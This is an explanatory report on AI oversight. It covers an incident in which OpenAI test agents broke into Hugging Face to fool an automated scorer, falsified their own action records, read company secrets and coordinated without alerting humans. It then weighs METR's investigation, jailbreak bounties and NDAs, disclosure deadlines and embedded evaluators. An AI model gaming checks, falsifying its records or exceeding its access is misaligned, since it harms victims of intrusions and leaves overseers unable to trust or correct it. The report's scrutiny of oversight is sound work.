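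Other companies wanted more information sooner. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the announcement, saying the investigation was still under way. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to put $100 million of computing power into cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI replied on July 25 that it was conducting a thorough review. It gave a much fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, and the technical report followed three weeks later. OpenAI had promised more detail from the start, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure mattered.

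The final report has gaps too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that it omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and is less technical than the account Hugging Face had published in July. Because Hugging Face kept its own records of the attack, the public does not have to rely on OpenAI for what happened on Hugging Face's servers, but no other company had records of what happened inside OpenAI.

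### The terms of the outside investigation

On July 28, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents in which agents act against their developers' intentions and let independent investigators examine the most serious ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They saw about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from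 the message board. They could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It used them to analyze OpenAI's own data, so this was not income in the usual sense. Still, an investigation on this scale would have been expensive for a nonprofit to run without the company's help.

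OpenAI set the period in scope as June 26 to July 13. Forlini gives July 7 to July 13, as does Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, probably because nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. OpenAI's longer period includes the June 27 alert, but that made little difference because the agreement ruled out assessing how OpenAI had responded.

The investigators could address seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The investigators found that it had. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be hacked in the way the instructions require, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways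 to cheat. The finding is useful, but it also favors OpenAI because it shifts some of the blame from the models to the test.

The longer list of excluded subjects covers the message boards in May, the takeover of OpenAI's cluster after July 13, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The agreement also left out three questions from METR's July proposal: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

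OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information, but it agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It redacted material mainly to protect intellectual property. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

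The reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices, and in a few places they mention details that they could not confirm because they had already left. But a developer has good reason to keep such data on its premises. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that someone had stolen a key to a partner company's model from a server that a METR researcher ran personally.

### What the third visit changed

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, and about 200 more when they asked. Its staff had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion.

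On their second visit, the investigators tried to estimate how much they were missing. They took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent behind only three of those. This suggested that most of the relevant transcripts were missing from the set they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and agreed, estimating that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

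OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. It had picked these with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators ran their check again on 100 random messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and linked another six to a particular agent or its script.

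The additional transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though every case they found was a small and obvious test. Even an honest report would have missed this if the work had ended after two visits.

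The investigation also found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked and then fool it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. This finding corrected OpenAI's statement in July that the models were after the test's solutions. Hugging Face had likewise believed that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the benchmark's materials, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, acknowledges having repeated the earlier explanation.

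OpenAI deserves credit for much of this. In early August, METR offered to publish with the smaller set of transcripts if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI at first chose that option, saying a complete set would take much longer to put together. But after the second visit, it confirmed that its own selection was incomplete, gathered more data and let the investigators use its models at ten times the original rate, and the result made the incident look worse.

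A more serious weakness was that the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, which was too much for three people to read in six days. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

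OpenAI's investigators could have checked at least a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's work with another developer's open-weight model, run on OpenAI's own computers. Using a rival's model might otherwise have meant sending that company confidential data. Hugging Face got around a similar problem in July by analyzing its logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers.

### What METR admitted about its drafting

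In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues disclose their own conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and wants them to keep sharing information about incidents. The investigators knew that what they wrote might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

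Both statements can be true. Writers can keep every finding and still soften its wording, move it further down or leave out a sharp comparison. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators say that its comments led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The report's numbers are therefore more trustworthy than its evaluative language. A wish for future invitations could most easily affect judgments such as the investigators' statement that OpenAI's cooperation "sets an excellent precedent".

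The report still includes facts that embarrass OpenAI. It describes agents that knew the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway, without any of them alerting a human. It also shows how much of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts OpenAI first supplied. An organization mainly concerned with pleasing OpenAI would have left some of this out, along with the footnote.

Readers cannot tell which judgment calls the footnote refers to. METR was more specific in its review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, where it disclosed how many objections the draft had contained and how many remained in the final version. A similar list of what changed after each round of OpenAI's comments, with confidential details removed, would have let readers judge how much the relationship had mattered. That would be worth knowing even if OpenAI made no threats, because the investigators could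 anticipate its reaction.

### A check on the agents, not on the company

Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, have objected to this arrangement. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that the only people known to have examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." They want a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

Platformer defends OpenAI by pointing out that the company did not have to publish so much detail or give outsiders access. That is a fair defense when compared with doing nothing. A developer that hears only complaints after opening its records will probably be less willing to open them next time, which is the effect METR worried about.

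But the terms did not address the greatest conflict of interest. OpenAI had relatively little reason to misdescribe how the agents talked to each other, but much more reason to give a favorable account of its own decisions, such as letting the June test continue, restarting the hacking tests on July 7 and leaving research tests largely unmonitored. Investigators could examine what the agents had done but not whether the company had been careless, so the public has only OpenAI's word on that.

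OpenAI's own account includes some damaging admissions. The agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored on OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Axios also reports OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods, which may have encouraged the behavior. These admissions are believable because they hurt the company, but they cannot show whether it left out anything worse.

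The biggest gap concerns the days after July 13. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, notes that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting, unauthorized copies of themselves inside OpenAI, or having copied their own model out of the company. He doubts this happened. OpenAI says it rebuilt the affected cluster and shut down the whole family of research models. It also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. But CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and assisting its lawyers, which American companies often arrange because it can keep investigators' findings out of later lawsuits. An obvious next step would be for METR to review those days on the same terms as its first review.

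State officials may learn more, because they can demand documents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and others have asked the company to preserve its records.

In response to the incident, OpenAI stopped work on the research model on July 25 and paused some other training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. It also delayed the release of Astra. These disruptions to its own work suggest that its leaders took the incident seriously once they knew about it.

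### Anthropic and Meta

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Axios covers both disclosures in one sentence.

Anthropic could probably have stayed silent about its break-ins because the victims had not noticed them, but OpenAI's main victim had already gone public. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its July 28 admission that models had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident, and into a few more during other tests. No outsider had made these break-ins public, so admitting them is better evidence of openness than the main announcement, although OpenAI did not name the services.

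OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to accept that its models had behaved badly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Anthropic had told Congress that its own incidents were mainly caused by a configuration error, a description it later withdrew.

A METR report published in May had already documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents defied their developers' intentions. So such behavior was not new in July, but it took an attack on a company that had its own logs and was willing to publish them before three developers told the public, within weeks, that their models had broken into other people's systems.

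## Can outside researchers and bug bounties correct the developer's account?

METR could examine OpenAI's records only on OpenAI's terms. By contrast, any outsider with an ordinary account can look for jailbreaks in a released model and show that the developer's safeguards are weaker than advertised. But the two companies that pay the most for jailbreaks require finders to keep quiet about them, and their main rivals offer no proper way to report one.

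Outsiders also can't test systems they don't have access to, so no bounty hunter could have found the message board on OpenAI's research network. Bounties can correct a developer's claims about its product safeguards, but they reveal very little about how its models behave inside the company.

### What the companies accept and pay for

In August 2024, when Anthropic started testing a program to pay for jailbreaks, no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

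Anthropic now has a permanent bounty for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Researchers apply, sign an NDA, and receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the latest model and its safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new technique. Anthropic's staff decide the amount using an internal rubric, under what the company calls its "sole criteria and discretion".

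OpenAI's equivalent began in April 2026 as a short campaign. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the program permanent, starting with GPT-5.6. Participants still have to apply and sign an NDA.

OpenAI also has a public program, launched in March, for flaws such as hidden text that hijacks a customer's AI agent. The program excludes jailbreaks but accepts reports of outputs that reveal the company's proprietary information (OpenAI, 2026). It also accepts reports of agents taking harmful actions, which is the closest any of these companies comes to paying outsiders for misalignment incidents. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

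Google spends far more on bounties overall, paying over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Its program for AI products has a top reward of $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and a Google panel decides who is paid and how much. But the program excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports.

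Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the company excludes jailbreaks partly because they typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. This is a weak reason when the user is asking about weapons, because the victims would be people outside the session. Google also finds it hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters if only the first reporter gets paid. That is a real problem, but Anthropic and OpenAI decided to offer jailbreak bounties despite it.

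Google tells people to report bad answers through its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but they got no acknowledgment and had no way to explain how the jailbreak worked.

SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper says he used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. By his account, he got only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without telling him. But nine months later, FAR.AI still needed only $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, which doesn't suggest much progress. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this is not fully independent support for his coauthor's story.)

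The table shows where an outsider can take a jailbreak.

| Route | What it covers | Who can use it | Top reward | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's public form | Universal biological jailbreaks | Anyone | None offered | No stated rule |
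| Anthropic's hacking program | Hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Google's in-product feedback | Individual bad answers | Any user | None | No stated rule |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Any problem with a model | Anyone | None offered | No stated rule |
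| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | – | – | – |

Anthropic gives researchers who can't or won't join a bounty two ways to report a jailbreak. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form on which anyone can submit a universal biological jailbreak, and its security policy gives an email address for other jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that these researchers have nowhere safe to take a jailbreak related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is therefore slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. However, Anthropic doesn't promise a reply to either kind of report, and a researcher could reasonably wonder whether anyone will read theirs.

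### How a bounty can fix a jailbreak and keep it secret

Suppose a researcher in Anthropic's biological program finds a prompt that gets detailed answers to all the test questions. She submits it, and Anthropic's staff reproduce it and pay her $35,000. Engineers then use it to train a classifier that blocks the technique, so anyone who later thinks of it will probably fail. She might never have looked without the money and the free access, so the program has made the public safer.

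But the public won't hear about any of this unless Anthropic agrees. Under the NDA, she can reveal little more than that the program exists and that she took part in it. She couldn't tell anyone that a fix took four months, or contradict Anthropic if it later advertised how well its safeguards resist attack.

Anthropic has no such restriction, because participants agree to let it share or publish their submissions. It could announce that nobody succeeded one year without ever disclosing that 30 people succeeded in another. Readers wouldn't know how to interpret the missing results, just as they wouldn't with a test missing from a system card.

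The NDA also makes a low grade hard to challenge, because the researcher can't show her transcripts to an outside biologist for a second opinion. If Anthropic's staff decide that the model's answers were too vague to count, she gets less money or none, and Anthropic has one fewer universal jailbreak on record. Saving $35,000 means little to a company of Anthropic's size, and a company that grades unfairly will eventually lose its best testers. The stronger reason to grade harshly is that a confirmed universal jailbreak damages Anthropic's reputation.

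The same prompt might also work on Google's Gemini. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the NDAs leave it unclear whether the researcher may then tell Google. Anthropic itself can tell Google, and both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share such information. If Anthropic passes the jailbreak on promptly, the NDA does little harm. But the public doesn't know how often members use the agreement, and Anthropic has little commercial reason to hurry, since a rival's weak safeguards make its own look better. Developers outside the Forum might not hear about the jailbreak at all.

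Anthropic handles hacking jailbreaks very differently. In the program it opened after the Fable 5 dispute, anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an NDA. They can also tell other affected companies, and publish once the timing suits both sides. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security bugs has similar rules, including a promise to "never attempt to restrict" researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organizations.

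A developer could still use these rules to suppress a finding by delaying permission to publish. Researchers in the security program must keep their findings confidential until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can publish, and the company sets itself no deadline for doing so. The hacking program also pays nothing, so the people most willing to spend weeks on a difficult jailbreak may prefer the paid program, even though it requires them to keep quiet.

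Anthropic has also published the result of a paid contest on dangerous subjects. In February 2025, it invited people to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new classifiers meant to block questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 researchers took part in more than 300,000 chats, and four teams shared $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. The published result was mildly embarrassing for Anthropic but didn't give attackers instructions to follow.

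Bounty programs independent of AI developers can also publish counts of the jailbreaks they hold. After the government's action against Fable 5, 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* announced that 0DIN already held 11 jailbreaks that worked on the model. This count is useful because Anthropic had no control over it. But 0DIN's business depends on people worrying about jailbreaks, and readers can't tell from the count how many of the 11 would have helped a competent attacker.

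### What secrecy protects

AI developers have better arguments for keeping vulnerabilities secret than software companies usually do. Microsoft's customers need to know about a Windows bug fix because they have to install the patch, whereas Anthropic can add a classifier on its own servers without customers doing anything. One of the main reasons for publishing software flaws therefore doesn't apply.

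A published jailbreak can also remain useful to attackers after the developer has fixed the vulnerability. Fixes are often partial, so attackers may only need to change the wording. The original may still work on other companies' models, including open-weight ones. The test questions are sensitive as well, because they show what experts consider the hard steps in making a biological weapon.

An NDA may also make a company more willing to let outsiders test more. For an earlier program, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly. A company would be less willing to allow this if participants could post the results the next day, and it is much better to find a flaw before launch than after.

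These are good reasons to hide the prompts, the questions and the model's answers, but much weaker reasons to hide that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company didn't fix it until June.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but would let the researcher describe the work in general terms once the company had fixed the jailbreak or a deadline had passed. The researcher could also tell governments and other affected developers without asking permission.

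The simplest jailbreaks will be hard to describe publicly without revealing how to do them. If a technique is just asking the question in an unusual language, even a general description is enough for someone to copy it. For these, the researcher could publish only the date, the severity rating and how long the company took to fix the flaw, which would still give the public more information than it gets now.

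Strict NDAs may also deter good testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biological bounty but thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, wonders why anyone would sign one for the "privilege" of telling an organization what is wrong with it. One comment and one expert's opinion don't show how many good testers NDAs deter, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how many people apply. But Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel may sell their jailbreaks on the black market.

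Others post their claims on X. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots on subjects such as explosives and cyberattacks, which he presented as proof of a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a real one would have to get past its core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Readers can't tell from screenshots who is right, and publishing enough evidence to show it could be dangerous.

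### Why software researchers set deadlines

In November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by founding the CERT Coordination Center, which passed researchers' reports to software makers and later published warnings.

Companies could still take as long as they liked to fix flaws. By the 1990s, frustrated researchers were pressuring them by publishing flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. This also helped criminals exploit the flaws. Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. In 2000, the CERT Coordination Center adopted a policy of publishing most flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch was ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, later chose 90 days.

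Some evidence suggests that publication makes companies release patches faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied flaws recorded by the center and by SecurityFocus, a security website. Once a flaw was public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, raising a company's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1% to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

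Arora and his coauthors measured the effect of publication, while a bounty with a deadline would rely mostly on the threat of it. The threat probably works too, since a company that expects to be rushed after publication would rather finish beforehand. It is less certain that the result applies to jailbreaks. Software customers could see that they had no patch and complain, but few of an AI developer's customers would notice a missing classifier, and some would prefer not to have one.

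Anthropic itself sets deadlines for disclosure when its models find flaws in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, from January 2027 it will aim to share details publicly after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Until then the deadline is 90 days. If a software maker doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try to take the matter to an outside coordinator.

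Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. A software maker that takes three months to fix a flaw therefore gives attackers more of a chance than it used to. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, since attackers can use AI to search for those too. Yet Anthropic gives other companies 30 days to deal with a serious flaw, while people who find biological jailbreaks in its own models have to wait indefinitely.

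The difference is partly reasonable, for the reasons above. But Anthropic already generally waits 30 days after a patch comes out before publishing the full technical details, and a similar approach would suit jailbreaks. It could let bounty participants announce that a biological jailbreak had existed but keep the technical details secret for much longer, or permanently.

Google has gone further for ordinary bugs. In *Expanding Transparency*, it says it will automatically publish any report that earns $10,000 or more from its main bounty program, at least 30 days after the fix. This applies to reports submitted since December 1, 2026, except those from special events involving unreleased products. Google hopes other companies will do the same. The rule won't make any jailbreaks public, though, because Google doesn't pay for them.

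### Protection from bans and lawsuits

Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. A researcher's question about how to culture a pathogen looks the same as a terrorist's, so automated systems may ban the account halfway through the work. The researcher may also worry about being sued.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Under a technical one, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. To stop criminals from claiming to be researchers, a developer could let universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, or offer a fair appeal to anyone it bans.

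Which of the two protections researchers need depends on their position. A well-known professor might not fear a lawsuit from a company that dislikes bad publicity, but would still lose weeks of work if banned. An amateur without a lawyer has reason to fear both a lawsuit and a ban.

Anthropic offers legal protection to people who look for bugs in its ordinary software, if they have acted in good faith in Anthropic's "sole determination". The policy puts jailbreaks out of scope but invites researchers to report them by email, so it isn't clear whether someone who does so is protected. People in the biological bounty are safer because Anthropic has authorized their testing, but everyone else's protection depends on a decision by the company whose product they are criticizing.

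It is hard to measure how much research these fears prevent, because researchers don't publish the tests they decide not to run. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI described, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of researchers being deterred would help make the case for legal protection. The argument for protection still rests more on the wording of companies' terms than on known examples.

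*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 coauthors, broadened the proposal. It called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs that cover safety as well as security, and a center to pass each report to every affected company. According to Bugcrowd, whose founder was a coauthor, the form should include the system tested, the time, a description of the flaw and the steps for reproducing it. Those details would make it harder for a company to dismiss a report as too vague to act on.

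Two of the paper's coauthors, Cohen and Sherrets, work for HackerOne. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, they argue for making disclosure the default and point to the company's own work with Anthropic. HackerOne hosts Anthropic's bounties, and OpenAI's public safety program runs on Bugcrowd, as SecurityWeek reports. Both platforms would profit from the paper's recommendations. Bugcrowd argues that email addresses are not enough for receiving reports and that platforms like its own have a significant role. SpaceXAI's handling of Barton-Cooper's email suggests that Bugcrowd is at least partly right. But both platforms depend on the developers as customers, which gives them a reason to recommend more bounties and to limit their criticism of the NDAs.

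### Who should grade the reports?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its rubric in enough detail for an expert in the field to apply it. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could then appeal to an independent expert. The developer could still overrule the expert, but only with a senior executive's approval, and it would have to include the decision in published statistics.

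Suppose 40 researchers appeal in a year, the independent expert sides with 25 of them, and the company overrules the expert 20 times. The company has kept control of its ratings and revealed no dangerous information, but anyone reading the totals can see that something is wrong. If the company had overruled the expert only once, the totals would give it evidence of fair grading, which it currently has no good way to provide.

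Anthropic has published a draft rubric for hacking jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a similar one. Anthropic has not published the rubric for its biological bounty. OpenAI's rubric for its own biological bounty looks simpler, because a jailbreak succeeds only if it gets answers to all the questions, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide whether an answer is good enough. Neither company's published terms for these bounties include an independent appeal.

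Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have interests at stake. FAR.AI tests models for developers, including OpenAI, and has tested released models for the EU's AI Office. Gleave is also on METR's board. Independent grading would probably create more work for organizations like these. But Gleave is publicly criticizing companies that his organization works for, and anyone can check the most important part of the criticism by reading the bounties' terms. He also says that FAR.AI's connections don't solve the problem, because developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the flaws.

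### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In the longer term, the two authors would give much of this work to a third-party clearinghouse modeled on the CERT Coordination Center. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would verify the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak against a common standard, and notify all the affected developers and relevant governments at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix it. After that, the researcher could publish and collect a reward, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

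Under this arrangement, Anthropic and Google would hear on the same day about a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Gemini. Their records would also be comparable, because one organization would have graded both.

In July 2026, academics at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released an early version called FLARE-AI, free, open-source software that sends reports of AI flaws directly into the CERT Coordination Center's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that it depends on developers choosing to engage. Only DeepSeek has a statement in the center's 2025 jailbreak notice, which is discouraging. If developers don't engage, a center can still tell the public about a flaw by publishing a notice, but it can't make anyone fix it.

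A clearinghouse would also have to handle many bad reports. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google's main program now gets 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. Software could screen many jailbreak reports cheaply by running the submitted prompt on the model several times, but deciding whether the resulting biology is correct requires experts, who are scarce and expensive. The clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks for every major model would also be an obvious target for thieves.

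Funding is a harder problem because, under the proposal, participating developers would pay for the rewards. A clearinghouse that embarrassed them too often could lose some of its income. Compulsory fees or government funding would make it more independent, but no law requires either.

Existing NDAs would also limit what a clearinghouse receives. The people most likely to find a universal biological jailbreak have a strong reason to join the OpenAI or Anthropic bounty first, because those programs pay up to $50,000 and provide legal protection. Once they submit a jailbreak there, they can't give it to a clearinghouse without the company's permission. Unless the developers add the exceptions that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, the clearinghouse's figures could leave out many of the most serious jailbreaks and make the companies with the highest-paying secret bounties look safer than they are.

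## Can evaluators who depend on the company for access be independent?

A bug bounty hunter can attack a released model but can't check whether monitors were running while the company trained the next one. An outsider needs internal records and conversations with staff to check that. The company grants this access and can refuse it next time.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators far more access than before. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He wanted every leading developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how well its models were aligned. Sam Altman said the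 same day that OpenAI would follow, and he too promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Within about a month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump unveiled after meeting industry leaders. The accord is voluntary, and NPR took it as a sign that no regulation was coming for now. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. This is much less than Amodei and Altman had promised. A developer could probably meet the pledge on outside evaluation with an evaluator who stayed for a few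 weeks and saw only selected documents.

### Five parts of independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays for the work, grants access, sets the scope and controls publication, and on any personal or business ties to the developer. Independence in one of these areas doesn't make up for a lack of it in another. For example, a charity might pay for a study by evaluators who have no ties to the developer, and the developer might have no power to change their report. If the developer chose the transcripts they read, as OpenAI did at the start of the Hugging Face investigation, it could still have influenced what they found.

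On September 18, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds. An evaluator could meet all of these conditions and still see only what the company chose to show it.

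Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. OpenAI signed up four organizations in November: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that examines the quality of AI evaluations; and Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability, the analysis of a model's internal computations.

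The table applies the five parts to each arrangement. Its entries come mainly from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The developer grants the access in every case, so the third column describes how much access evaluators get.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Scope | Publication | Other ties |
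|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, as announced; more limited in October | Models, alignment and safeguards, with details to be settled | No standard in September; limited rights in October | Large commercial partnership with Anthropic |
| METR, at OpenAI | METR's donors | Records and saved versions of the model from one training run | That run only, but METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors | Free computing; personal ties to AI company staff |
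| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | OpenAI provides the computing | Selected models, data and staff | Four agreed claims about subversion | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | Earlier joint research with OpenAI |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI provides the computing | Selected models, alignment tests and staff | Quality and coverage of those tests | No public results about internal-only models | Both sides intend a second assessment |
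| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Goodfire sells its technology to AI developers | "Deep access" to models and training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | OpenAI considered buying it; Anthropic has invested in it |

OpenAI's general practice is to compensate outside assessors with money or computing and never to tie payment to their results, according to a summary of its 2025 policy by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. This removes the most obvious way of buying a favorable report. But an evaluator who wants another contract may still have a reason to report favorably.

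### A consultant that also sells Claude

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations at Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, although it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that neither source exists yet.

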